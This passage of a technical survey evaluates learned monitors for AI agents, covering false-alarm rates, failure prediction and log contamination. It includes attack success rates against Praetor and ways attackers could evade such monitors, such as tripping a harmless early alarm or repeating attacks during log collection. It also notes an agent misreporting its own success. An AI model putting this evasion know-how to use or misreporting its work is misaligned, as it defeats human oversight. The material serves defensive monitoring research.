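| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The last two columns are relative to the agent without a monitor. Stopping at 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe runs, mainly because it prevents nearly all runs from finishing. Warning at 0.9 prevents more unsafe runs than stopping at 0.5 and lets more runs finish, so the choice of response mattered about as much as the threshold. However, the agent's mistakes here were accidents, and a warning in the prompt may do little for an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

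Cho and colleagues tried ProbGuard's method without hand-written predicates, using the last event as the state and treating the events most typical of failed runs as unsafe. On five datasets, this version's average AUROC for predicting failure was 0.641, against 0.817 for their own classifier, even though they picked the best of 20 settings for ProbGuard on each dataset. Their classifier also uses information such as message lengths and error rates, which is a more likely reason for the gap than the one they suggest, that ProbGuard's states had too few visits. Their own automaton also has one state per event, so it should have the same problem. The result does support their other point, that ProbGuard depends on good predicates.

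### Why most alarms are false

Two in five of the household runs were unsafe without a monitor. Bad runs are usually much rarer in a deployed system, so a monitor with the same error rates would raise a larger share of false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of bad runs and 2 per cent of good ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad runs and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 4.5 per cent of its 2,093 alarms would be real.

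Better detection hardly helps. If the monitor caught every bad run, the share would rise to 4.8 per cent. Fewer false alarms make a much larger difference:

| False alarm rate | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare attacks are. The effect remains strong even when attacks are far more common. In an example from the University of Texas lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, 1 per cent of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time, so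 about 92 per cent of alarms are false.

For about half the alarms in the table to be real, the false alarm rate has to be near 0.1 per cent, and calibrating a monitor to that rate takes at least 999 held-out runs. A false alarm rate per step can look misleadingly low. If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 will flag about 2 per cent of good 20-step runs.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At 10,000 runs a day, the monitor with the 2 per cent rate raises about 209 alarms, and reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours. According to the Texas slides, people disable or ignore a system that raises too many alarms.

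*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, while ignoring alarms makes the monitor pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. Waiting for more evidence can help. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flagged the run, the chance that the run was bad would rise from 4.5 to 69 per cent. However, two alarms from one model about the same run are not independent, and waiting does not help if the system's next step is the harmful one, such as sending an email.

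### Choosing a response

A monitor can log the deviation, warn someone, pause the run for a reviewer or block the step. When the monitor is wrong, the consequences depend on which of these it does.

| Response | If the run was acceptable | If the run was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Log | almost no cost | the harm occurs, but there is a record |
| Warn | someone loses a little time | the harm may occur before anyone reacts |
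| Pause | the customer waits for a reviewer | the reviewer can prevent the harm |
| Block | the task may fail | the step does not happen |

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that blocking would prevent if it is, and C the harm that blocking an acceptable step would cause. Blocking is worthwhile on average if *p* × H is greater than (1 − *p*) × C. When *p* is 4.5 per cent, H has to be more than 21 times C. If a false alarm only delays a reply, blocking may well be justified to prevent a leak of customer data, but not to prevent an unnecessary search.

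The response should therefore depend on the step as well as the score. If the support agent searches a fourth time, logging is enough, because a search changes nothing. If it goes from read to send, a pause is justified, because nobody can recall the email once it is sent, but it may be the receipt that the customer asked for. Blocking every unknown step, as Praetor does, makes more sense for an agent with a narrow task, because few of its acceptable runs contain unknown steps. Pausing relies on the reviewer to check each step, but the reviewer will see mostly false alarms and may start to approve them without looking.

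### The model's state after an alarm

When a run takes a step for which the automaton has no transition, the automaton has no next state, but the run may continue. If the monitor stops following the run at that point, the rest goes unchecked, so an attacker could set off a harmless alarm early to escape notice later.

The monitor should update the model's state according to whether the step happened. If the monitor blocked the email after read, the model should stay in the read state, where a summary followed by a send is normal. If a reviewer let the email through, the model should move to the send state. If it stayed in the read state, the monitor would accept a summary and a second email as though the first had never been sent.

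After a deviation, a monitor that uses last-event merging can resume easily because the latest event determines the state. If the state depends on a window of several events, the monitor may reach a combination that never occurred in training. It then has to use a shorter window until the full window matches a combination from training again. Automata learned with Alergia or *k*-tails have no rule for finding the state from recent events, so the engineer might keep every state that the latest event can lead to and discard those that later events rule out.

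The model has no state for an event outside its alphabet, such as a call to a new translation tool. The monitor can raise one alarm, skip the event, and check the next step from the state before it. Cho and colleagues note that a run may recover in this way after an inserted event. Replay fitness fell by 0.11 on average when they inserted random events at a rate of 10 per cent, and by 0.20 when they replaced events instead.

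Fitness therefore depends on how the replay continues. With the automaton trained on the support agent's first nine runs, the tenth run's fitness rises from two fifths to four fifths if replay continues from the search state after the missing step.

The surprise score needs a similar decision, because once the running total passes the limit, it stays above it and the alarm would repeat at every later step. The monitor can report the run once and start a new total, but the limit was set from complete held-out runs, so it does not apply to the remainder of a run.

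ProbGuard avoids most of these problems because it recomputes its state from the predicates at each step, so it can still identify the current state after an unexpected transition. It has no forecast, however, for a combination of predicates that never appeared in training. The engineer has to choose a default for that case, and treating the state as unsafe is the cautious option.

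## How well such monitors have worked on AI agents

Researchers have tested learned models on AI agents mainly to predict whether a run will fail at its task and to stop attacks. These studies used benchmarks and synthetic tasks, and none reports how a monitor performed on a live system, where real users make the requests and bad runs are usually rare.

### Why a high F1 can mean little

Cho and colleagues simulated a monitor on recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. The monitor follows each run through their last-event automaton and raises an alarm when the run loops through the same states too often or visits too few different ones, with limits set from the training runs. On average, the alarm came 32 per cent of the way through a run.

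The monitor flagged 95.5 per cent of the runs that failed, which is its recall, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were right, which is its precision. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The monitor's F1 score was 0.904. However, 84.3 per cent of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would give a precision of 0.843, a recall of 1 and a higher F1 of about 0.91.

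The test set contains 400 runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded. We can use the published rates to work out how many of each the monitor flagged. The last four rows of the table are for simpler rules that use only the cycle rate, which measures how much a run loops.

| Rule | Failed runs flagged (of 337) | Successful runs flagged (of 63) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 337 | 63 | 84.3% | 0.914 |
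| Two-rule monitor | 322 | 53 | 85.9% | 0.904 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 | 45 | 86.4% | 0.858 |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 220 | 23 | 90.5% | 0.759 |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 | 6 | 95.6% | 0.553 |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 100% | 0.203 |

The two-rule monitor flagged 53 of the 63 successful runs, so it was close to flagging everything. F1 doesn't count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, and when most runs fail, it tends to be higher for rules that flag more runs. The strictest rule in the table has the worst F1 but would be the safest for stopping runs automatically, because it caught 38 failures without a false alarm. With only 63 successful runs, though, its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 5 per cent.

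The AUROC is a fairer measure here because it compares the risk scores of failed runs with those of successful ones. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one failed and one successful run, in which the failed run scores higher, counting a tie as half. If three failed runs score 9, 6 and 4, and two successful runs score 5 and 3, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Flagging every run amounts to giving them all the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random scoring would get on average. If the test set had contained even more failed runs, flagging everything would have had a higher F1 but the same AUROC.

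Features from the automaton had an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through a SWE-agent run, the checkpoint closest to the monitor's average alarm. They contain some early information about failure, but not much. AUROC is also a limited measure because it averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms, and doesn't show what share of alarms will be real.

The monitor did better on the airline customer-service agent, flagging 79 per cent of failed runs and about 37 per cent of successful ones. On the retail agent, it flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones. On SWE-smith, the other coding dataset, it flagged nearly every run.

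Looping is a sign of trouble for some agents but not others. On SWE-agent, failed runs averaged 54.8 loops and successful runs 25.3. On WebArena, failed runs averaged 6.4 and successful runs 9.9, so a limit on loops would tend to flag successful runs more often than failed ones. Even on SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found two groups of failures. In one, which made up 44 per cent of failed runs, the agent got stuck in a long cycle of edits. In the other, it stopped after about 29 steps and nearly always submitted a wrong solution. A loop detector is unlikely to catch this second group.

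### Which measurements predict failure

Replay fitness alone predicts failure about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.50). Cho and colleagues built their automata from both successful and failed runs, so the automata can replay nearly every step of either kind, and the score hardly varies.

A classifier that uses the automaton to organise other measurements worked better. For each state, it uses how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. It also uses five measures of surprise, including the average, the highest value and the change between the first and second half of the run. The classifier combines these in many small decision trees. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telecom agent, with 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.903 on WebArena. On ATBench, the only one of the nine datasets with labels for safety instead of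 task success, it was 0.894.

Training this classifier requires labels showing which past runs failed. A monitor that only flags unusual behaviour doesn't need labels, but it may not predict failure. The average surprise per event, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.719 on SWE-smith but only 0.452 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than chance. This is likely because most SWE-agent runs fail, so a model of its usual behaviour mostly describes failing runs.

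Simple statistics predict failure almost as well as the automaton's features. Cho and colleagues gave a logistic regression classifier only counts of events, counts of event pairs, and summary figures such as the run's length. On SWE-agent its AUROC was 0.793, against 0.813 for the same classifier with the per-state features. On SWE-smith the figures were 0.703 and 0.718. The SWE-agent gap of 0.02 is about as large as the variation between repeated splits of the training data. The comparison also favours the automaton, because only its features include message lengths and error rates.

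They also trained three types of neural network on seven datasets, first with event counts, length and entropy, then with the per-state features. The per-state features gave a higher AUROC in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The largest improvement was on the retail agent, where the AUROC of a GRU, a small neural network that processes a sequence step by step, rose from 0.698 to 0.789. Again, the extra information about messages and errors may explain the gains. The best result was 0.941, on the telecom agent. In cross-validation on that agent, a simple network without any automaton reached 0.962, compared with 0.946 for the main classifier.

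Neural sequence models can also predict the next event better than the automaton. On SWE-agent, an LSTM network had an average surprise of 0.51 bits per event, against 1.07 for the automaton, although the two tests split the data differently. If ordinary steps are less surprising, unusual ones should stand out more. The automaton's advantages are that an engineer can read it and that it can replay a whole run in about 0.01 milliseconds.

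One comparison does support the automaton's structure. Cho and colleagues took the same per-state measurements from automata learned with Alergia, which have more states. The cross-validated AUROC was lower on eight of nine datasets, including the telecom agent, where it was 0.748 instead of 0.923. With more states, each state is visited less often, so its measurements are less reliable.

Some of the AUROC figures may overstate performance on new tasks. In the retail dataset, four language models worked on the same 114 tasks, giving 16 runs per task and 1,824 in total. Cho and colleagues split the runs at random, which puts nearly every task in both the training and the test data. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise difficult tasks as well as failing behaviour. When they trained it on one language model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC on the three customer-service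 datasets fell from 0.877 to 0.786. The lowest result for any pair of models was 0.54.

Most of these figures also come from complete runs, when a warning would be too late. On SWE-agent, one of the strongest signs of success was that the agent ended by submitting a solution. The classifier's AUROC in cross-validation was 0.722 halfway through the runs and 0.784 at the end. Guessing gives 0.5, so by halfway the classifier had 78 per cent of its final advantage over guessing. Cho and colleagues report 92 per cent because they compare the raw scores. The halfway point is also unknown while a run is still in progress.

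### Earlier warnings with PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor meant to warn of failure during a run. After every step, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

1. A fixed program extracts the tool, its arguments, the result, the status and other fields from the step. A language model proposes the extraction rules in advance but plays no part in the monitoring.
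2. A small neural network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event categories, depending on the benchmark.
3. A GRU combines the new event with its memory of earlier ones and updates the risk score.

Training adjusts the event categories and the GRU together, using only the final outcomes of past runs as labels. The categories therefore separate steps according to what helps predict failure, whereas TriCEGAR's decision tree separates them according to what helps predict the next call. The drawback is that the categories have no names, and one category may contain quite different actions.

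Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on runs by 17 agent programs and 39 language models from four benchmarks, which covered web tasks, customer service, agent skills and command-line work. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common failure is, so scores are comparable only within a benchmark. PrefixGuard's AUPRC was 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points higher than that of the best baseline, an LSTM that used only each step's tool and status.

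PrefixGuard's alarm threshold was set on held-out successful runs, with a target false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The monitor then caught between 56.1 and 93.0 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two of the baselines caught 81 to 100 per cent of failures on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, while PrefixGuard's came earlier. In one failed telephone-support run of 20 steps, its first alarm came at step 13. The agent went on repeating repairs and gave up with the phone's network mode still set to 2G.

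These warnings come from the GRU. Huang and colleagues then build an automaton from the same events, mainly to show people how a run reached a risky state. They use Alergia's test but compare the risk of failure both at two states and at the states that follow them. The automata had 5.0 to 32.3 states on average and kept 90.9 per cent of the GRU's AUPRC.

The automaton would still raise somewhat different alarms from the GRU. On three benchmarks, 64 to 88 per cent of its alarms matched one from the GRU, but on WebArena only 37 to 76 per cent did. One reason is that a state can mix runs with different risks. Huang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to the customer-service automaton that the agent must read something between any two changes. This split one state, with an overall risk of 0.138, into three with risks of 0.098, 0.158 and 0.308, and the automaton's AUPRC rose from 0.457 to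 0.510.

PrefixGuard's results provide little support for the idea that the order of steps is what matters. Huang and colleagues compared their monitor with a network that pools information from the steps and ignores their order. The monitor was 2.4 percentage points better on WebArena and 0.5 points better on agent skills, but 2.4 points worse on customer service and 1.8 points worse on command-line work. They attribute the gain over the baselines to a recurrent network run on full step records. The pooled network's results suggest that most of the gain comes from the full records, which contain much information that an alphabet of tool names leaves out.

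They also checked 359 retail runs against five hand-written rules, such as that the agent may cancel only pending orders. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. Because the automaton can combine steps into paths that never occurred, they confirmed every violation in the original trace. A rule checker working directly on the traces could have found the same violations.

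Huang and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard on new tasks or new agents, so its figures may be optimistic in the same way as those of Cho and colleagues.

### Blocking unknown steps with Praetor

Dang's gateway Praetor, published in April 2026, needs no examples of failed runs or attacks, only normal ones. Its states record the latest calls, and each transition has limits on the arguments:

- A number must lie within the range seen in training, widened by 5 per cent of the lowest and highest values.
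- A text must be similar in meaning to the training examples. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, and the new one must not lie too far from their average.
- A value from a fixed list must have occurred in training. The same applies to texts in sensitive fields, such as file paths.

If a call has no matching transition or breaks a limit, Praetor blocks it, records it and returns an error to the agent. The state stays the same, so the agent can try something else.

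Praetor also deletes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, because their argument limits would be unreliable. On the support agent's ten-run log, this would delete the state for a second search, which occurred only once. As written, the rule would also delete the final state of every run, which has no outgoing transitions, and then the states before it, until only the start state was left. The actual program presumably exempts final states.

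Dang made 1,000 attempts with each type of attack in each scenario, using attacks from the public collection Agent Security Bench. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three structured workflows: customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration. Aegis is an existing scanner that checks each call without using the order of earlier calls.

| Type of attack | No defence | Aegis | Praetor |
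|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the request | 86.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Malicious instructions in data the agent reads | 78.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Data theft over several steps | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Manipulated tools | 68.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Manipulated memory | 72.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 |

Two thirds of the difference between 12.8 and 2.2 per cent comes from data theft over several steps, where checking the order of calls should help most. In the customer-service scenario, though, 42 per cent of these attempts failed because they used a tool that never appeared in the training runs, so a list of allowed tools would also have stopped them. For operating-system tasks, which involved 45 tools, the share was only 15 per cent.

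The limits on arguments also matter, since removing the check on texts raised the success rate of attacks with manipulated tools from 3.0 to 18.5 per cent.

In two other, less structured scenarios, attacks succeeded in 8.6 per cent of attempts against a travel planner and 12.6 per cent against a research agent. This brings the average over all five scenarios to 5.6 per cent. Dang gives no five-scenario average for Aegis, so the 5.6 per cent is not comparable with the 12.8 per cent. The results support his view that Praetor suits agents with a narrow, repetitive task.

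These figures depend strongly on how many earlier calls Praetor records in each state. With one, 15 per cent of attacks succeeded, which is worse than Aegis. With two, 8.5 per cent succeeded, and with three, 2.2 per cent. Adding a fourth and a fifth lowered this only to 2.1 and 2.0 per cent, while the share of benign tasks that failed rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 7.1 per cent. Three was therefore the best choice on this benchmark, but Dang chose it using these results, so the 2.2 per cent may be slightly optimistic and another agent may need a different number.

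The estimate of 2.0 per cent for failed benign tasks is based on very few runs. Dang trained Praetor on 400 normal runs and tested it on another 100, of which two failed. The 95 per cent interval is 0.2 to 7.0 per cent, and a failure rate at the upper end would be a serious problem for a busy support team. A test on 100 runs cannot give a rate of 3.2 or 7.1 per cent, so those figures must come from other runs or from averages that Dang doesn't describe. With 5,000 normal runs in the log, the failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent and attack success was 2.6 per cent. Dang recommends a log of about that size before a team lets Praetor block calls.

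The normal runs came from ToolBench and the attacks from a different benchmark. Some attacks may therefore have stood out because tool use or the phrasing of arguments differs between the two benchmarks. A stronger test would use normal and attacked runs of the same agent on the same tasks.

Praetor added about 2 milliseconds to each call, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Its main assumption is that the training runs contain no attacks. Dang ensured this by using selected benchmark runs, and excluded contaminated logs from the study. Even when trained on a clean log, the monitor misses harmful behaviour that fits the learned model.

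### Checking finished runs against a few good ones

Monitors that learn from hundreds or thousands of runs are of little use for a new task. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a validator developed at Microsoft that learns from 2 to 10 runs known to be correct. The validator checks an agent that operates ordinary software through the screen, and it uses screenshots as the states in its model.

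The validator first merges screenshots that represent the same situation. It compares them by visual similarity and, if that is inconclusive, uses a language model to decide whether the differences matter, as a new error message would but a different window border would not. It then looks for dominators, an idea from compiler design, in the merged graph. State *d* dominates state *s* if every path from the start to *s* goes through *d*. The validator treats the states that dominate a successful ending as essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state, even if it also contains other states.

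In the support agent's model, every path to the final email includes reading the ticket and writing the summary, but not every path includes searching. The validator would therefore fail a run that went from reading to sending without writing a summary, but pass a run with forty searches. It detects omitted steps but not unusual additions. It also checks how a run ended, so it produces a result only after the run is over.

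With only three training runs, the validator can wrongly treat a common step as essential. Suppose an optional step occurs in 80 per cent of correct runs. The chance that it occurs in all three training runs is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If it does, the validator will reject every later run without that step, which is a fifth of all correct runs. With ten training runs, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

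Sharma and colleagues tested the validator on an agent that used an extension for the code editor VS Code. They trained it on three correct runs and tested it on 25 others, of which 11 passed and 14 failed. Eleven of the failures occurred because the researchers had removed the extension to simulate a faulty product, and the other three were caused by the agent's own mistakes. The validator classified all 25 runs correctly.

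The baseline was the agent's own reports of its success. Sharma and colleagues say these reports were 82.2 per cent accurate, but no whole number of correct reports out of 25 gives that figure. They also list only two runs that the agent misreported, which would make the accuracy 92 per cent. The size of the improvement over the baseline is therefore unclear.

A perfect score on 25 runs is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89 per cent, even if the runs are independent. These runs were not independent, because the 11 product failures all had the same cause. A missing extension is also probably easier to detect than a subtle fault.

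The validator was less successful at explaining failures. It attributed 9 of 14 correctly (8 of the 11 product failures and 1 of the agent's 3 mistakes), fewer than the 11 it would have got right by always blaming the product.

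## Gaps and errors in the training logs

A team that starts from a deployed agent's logs can't be sure they are clean, whereas Dang chose benchmark runs without attacks. The logs may lack normal behaviour that the agent has not shown yet, include faulty runs, or have missing entries. If the team also uses labels for which runs went well, some labels may be wrong. Each defect affects the support agent's monitor differently.

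| Defect | Example | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | the log lacks the run with two searches | false alarm when the agent searches twice |
| Contamination | one logged run skipped the summary because of an attack | misses the same attack later |
| Lost entry | one normal run has lost its summary entry | misses an attack that skips the summary |
| Reordered entries | one normal run appears as read, send, summary | misses an attack that skips the summary |
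| Wrong label | a reviewer's label for a run is the wrong way round | either, depending on the run |

With last-event merging, an extra run can add transitions to the automaton but can't remove any. Missing runs therefore make the monitor too strict, and the team will soon notice the false alarms. Runs that don't belong in the log make it too lenient, so it may accept an attack without the team ever finding out.

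### Behaviour the log does not yet contain

For automata with one state per event, Cho and colleagues derive how many runs an engineer needs before the log is likely to contain every transition that the agent normally uses. Suppose there are *r* such transitions, each occurs in a run with probability at least *p*, and the runs are independent. A single run lacks a given transition with probability at most 1 − *p*, so *N* runs all lack it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is no greater than e^(−*Np*). The chance that at least one of the *r* transitions is missing can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, *r*e^(−*Np*). To keep this below δ, the engineer needs

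N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

The coding agent SWE-agent has 51 transitions. If *p* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then ln(51/0.05) is 6.93 and the engineer needs 6.93/0.01 = 693 runs.

The number of runs needed depends little on the number of transitions and far more on how often the rarest one occurs. If the engineer didn't know the number of transitions and counted all 600 possible ones for 24 events, the number of runs needed would rise only to about 940. For a transition that occurs in one run in 1,000, the engineer needs about 6,930 runs, and nobody knows this frequency in advance.

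The proof also leaves out the filter that deletes transitions seen only once. With that filter, a transition generally has to appear at least twice to stay in the model, which raises the number of runs required from 693 to about 920.

Cho and colleagues think the bound is conservative because replay fitness on SWE-agent levelled off early, reaching 0.99 after 240 of the 1,600 training runs. But fitness counts events, so rare steps barely affect it. Rare commands such as "cd" and "deactivate" kept appearing for the first time until about the 1,200th run. If every transition occurred in at least 1 per cent of runs, the chance that any was still missing by then would be at most about 0.03 per cent. The assumed minimum of 1 per cent was therefore probably too high for this agent.

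We can also bound the rate of false alarms from gaps without knowing *p*. A transition causes a false alarm only if it is missing from the log and then occurs in a new run, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. This probability is highest, at about 1/(2.72*N*), when *p* is about 1/*N*, because more common transitions are probably in the log already and rarer ones seldom occur. With 51 transitions and 693 runs, gaps can therefore cause false alarms in at most 2.7 per cent of new runs on average. Lowering this bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 18,800 runs. Consistent with this, fewer benign tasks failed when Dang trained Praetor on a larger log.

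An engineer can use a log to estimate the chance that the next run will contain a transition missing from that log. The estimate is the number of runs that contain a transition found in no other run, divided by the total number of runs. In the support agent's log, only the run with two searches contains such a transition, so the estimate is one in ten. I. J. Good published a similar estimate for unseen animal species in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

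These calculations assume that runs are independent. Cho and colleagues found that dependence raised the number of runs needed by about 11 per cent on average, which would increase it from 693 to about 770. The effect can be much larger for a rare step that occurs in only one kind of task. Cho and colleagues' retail dataset has 1,824 runs but only 114 tasks. Suppose 1 per cent of all possible tasks require a certain step, and every run of those tasks contains it. The chance that the dataset lacks the step is then 0.99¹¹⁴, or about 32 per cent. With 1,824 independent runs, it would be practically zero. The engineer should therefore count customers, tasks or weeks as well as runs.

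### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A step that never occurred in 300 visits to a state may still have a probability of up to about 1 per cent, because the chance of not seeing such a step in 300 visits is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A model with a single number for each transition can't represent this uncertainty. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses interval hidden Markov models, which have a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. In a hidden Markov model, the monitor doesn't see the current state, only observations whose probabilities depend on it. In one of the paper's examples, a plane approaching a runway has to judge from camera images where the ground vehicles are.

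Their monitor estimates the risk that the system will break a safety rule within a fixed number of steps. Many models fit within the intervals, and the monitor uses the highest risk that any of them gives. If the true model is among them, the estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that uses the exact probabilities. Trying every model would be impossible, but Skurka and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether this highest risk exceeds a threshold.

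The household robot from ProbGuard shows the effect, if we ignore the limit on steps and assume that the monitor can see the state. With the stove on, the robot left the kitchen with probability 0.3 and came back in time with probability 0.5, so its risk of breaking the rule was about 0.18. If the data only narrow the probability of leaving to between 0.2 and 0.4, and of coming back to between 0.3 and 0.7, the risk is anywhere from 0.07 to 0.32. A monitor that warns at a risk of 0.3 would warn as soon as the stove was on if it used the upper figure, but not if it used the single estimate of 0.18. When the intervals are wide, a monitor that uses the upper figure therefore misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

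The program narrows the intervals by collecting more simulation runs and updating the limits for each transition from its observed frequency. A test shows where the monitor's risk estimates are still too uncertain, and the program refines the model there. Skurka and colleagues report better safety and accuracy on benchmarks from autonomous systems than with classifiers trained without a model on the same amount of data.

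The engineer has to supply the states and the possible transitions, for example from the laws of motion. This is reasonable for a plane, but for the support agent it would mean deciding in advance whether the step from read to send is possible, which is often what the team hoped to learn from the log. Intervals also don't protect against contamination. If an attack occurs in 5 per cent of the training runs, more data will narrow the interval around 5 per cent.

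### Faulty runs taken as normal

Engineers can reduce contamination by deleting rare transitions, on the assumption that faults are rarer than normal steps, but some faults may remain. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 per cent of runs and adds a transition that no normal run contains. A log of 300 runs will contain three faulty ones on average. If the program keeps every transition that appears in at least three runs, the faulty transition has about a 58 per cent chance of staying in the model.

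The table gives the chance that a transition stays in the model at different thresholds. For a given threshold, this chance depends only on how often the transition occurs, so it is the same for a fault and a legitimate step that occur equally often.

| Runs required to keep a transition | Occurs in 0.5% of runs | Occurs in 1% of runs | Occurs in 3% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 95% | 100% |
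| 2 | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 19% | 58% | 99% |
| 5 | 2% | 18% | 95% |

With a threshold of three, a legitimate step that occurs in 0.5 per cent of runs is missing from the model 81 per cent of the time: 22 per cent because it never occurred in the log, and 59 per cent because the filter deleted it. When the step is missing, every later run that includes it will cause a false alarm. A threshold of five removes the fault more often, but also nearly always removes the legitimate step.

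A larger log doesn't solve the problem. In 3,000 runs, the fault would appear about 30 times, so a filter with a threshold of three would almost always keep it. If the engineer raises the threshold in proportion, to 30, the filter still keeps the fault about half the time, and it deletes nearly every legitimate step that is half as common as the fault.

Even the mildest filter, which deletes only transitions seen once, makes the support agent's monitor raise an alarm at every repeated search. Repeated searches are harmless and occurred in one in ten logged runs, so this filter causes far too many false alarms.

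Cho and colleagues count every occurrence of a transition, so a transition that repeats within a single faulty run can pass their filter. If the support agent once opened the same ticket 40 times, the log would contain 39 steps from read to read, all from one run. Counting the runs that contain a transition avoids this, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can send the agent several requests while the team is collecting the log, because the attacker can repeat the attack until it passes the threshold.

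The engineer can keep rare transitions instead of deleting them, and set a limit on the surprise score above which a step raises an alarm. If the agent goes from read to send in 1 per cent of runs, that step has a surprise of 6.6 bits and may still raise an alarm. A legitimate step that is equally rare gets the same score, so no limit can separate the two, but the team can change the limit later without rebuilding the model.

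Contamination can also make the limit too high. Suppose the engineer sets it at the highest score among 99 held-out runs, and 1 per cent of runs contain the fault. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 99 is faulty. If one is, the limit is at least as high as its score, so a new run with the same score passes.

Another option is to train only on successful runs. How much this changes the model depends on the agent. Cho and colleagues learned separate automata from SWE-agent's successful and failed runs. The automaton for successful runs had 9 states and 16 transitions, while the one for failed runs had 25 and 60. All 16 additional states came from rare variants of tool output. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, since there were only 334 successful runs and 1,666 failed ones. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the two automata had the same structure,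 so leaving out the failed runs would not have changed which steps the monitor allows. Selecting by success also leaves in the log any attack that succeeds without making the agent fail at its task.

A person can resolve cases where frequency isn't enough. Reviewing every rare path is often too much work. In SWE-agent's log, 1,640 of the 2,000 runs had a unique path, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 137 hours. On WebArena, only 3.8 per cent of runs had a unique path. Reviewing rare transitions is more practical because an automaton has few of them. Reading three example runs for each of SWE-agent's 51 transitions would take about 13 hours.

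If the reviewer examines every transition that appears in five runs or fewer, the fault from the 300-run log has about an 87 per cent chance of being reviewed. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is absent from the log and an 8 per cent chance that it appears in more than five runs and is not reviewed. The reviewer can read all the runs behind a rare transition, including the legitimate ones that a filter would have deleted, but can't do this for common transitions. If one in ten runs containing a common transition is harmful, a random sample of three will include no harmful runs 73 per cent of the time.

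### Lost, reordered and irrelevant entries

A normal run can look like an attack if its record is incomplete. If the summary entry is missing from the log of a run that went read, summary, send, the log shows only read, send. Suppose each entry has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, and the log contains 1,000 runs in the same proportions as the original ten. The false step from read to send will then appear about six times, so a threshold of three will probably not remove it. If it stays, the model will treat the step as normal, and the monitor will miss an attack that uses it.

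Losses during monitoring have the opposite effect. Each complete run of the support agent contains one read and one summary, and the automaton has no path that skips either. If the monitor's own record loses 1 per cent of entries, about 2 per cent of normal runs will cause a false alarm. Losing a search or the final send causes no false alarm, because the remaining events still match a path in the automaton.

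Cho and colleagues tested this second situation by damaging the test runs while leaving the training log intact. When they swapped neighbouring events at a rate of 10 per cent, fitness fell by 0.04 on average and by about 0.11 on SWE-smith. It hardly changed on the web dataset Mind2Web, perhaps because most events there are clicks, and swapping two clicks has no effect. Cutting off the end of a run never lowered fitness, because their automata accept every unfinished run.

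If the gateway numbers the calls in each run, the engineer can put reordered entries back in order and see that a run with entries 1, 2 and 4 has lost one. The simplest response to lost entries is to leave incomplete runs out of the training log, but this removes a larger share of long runs than of short ones. At a loss rate of 1 per cent, about 3 per cent of three-step runs are incomplete, compared with 33 per cent of 40-step runs. The training log would then contain too few long runs, and the monitor would raise more false alarms on them.

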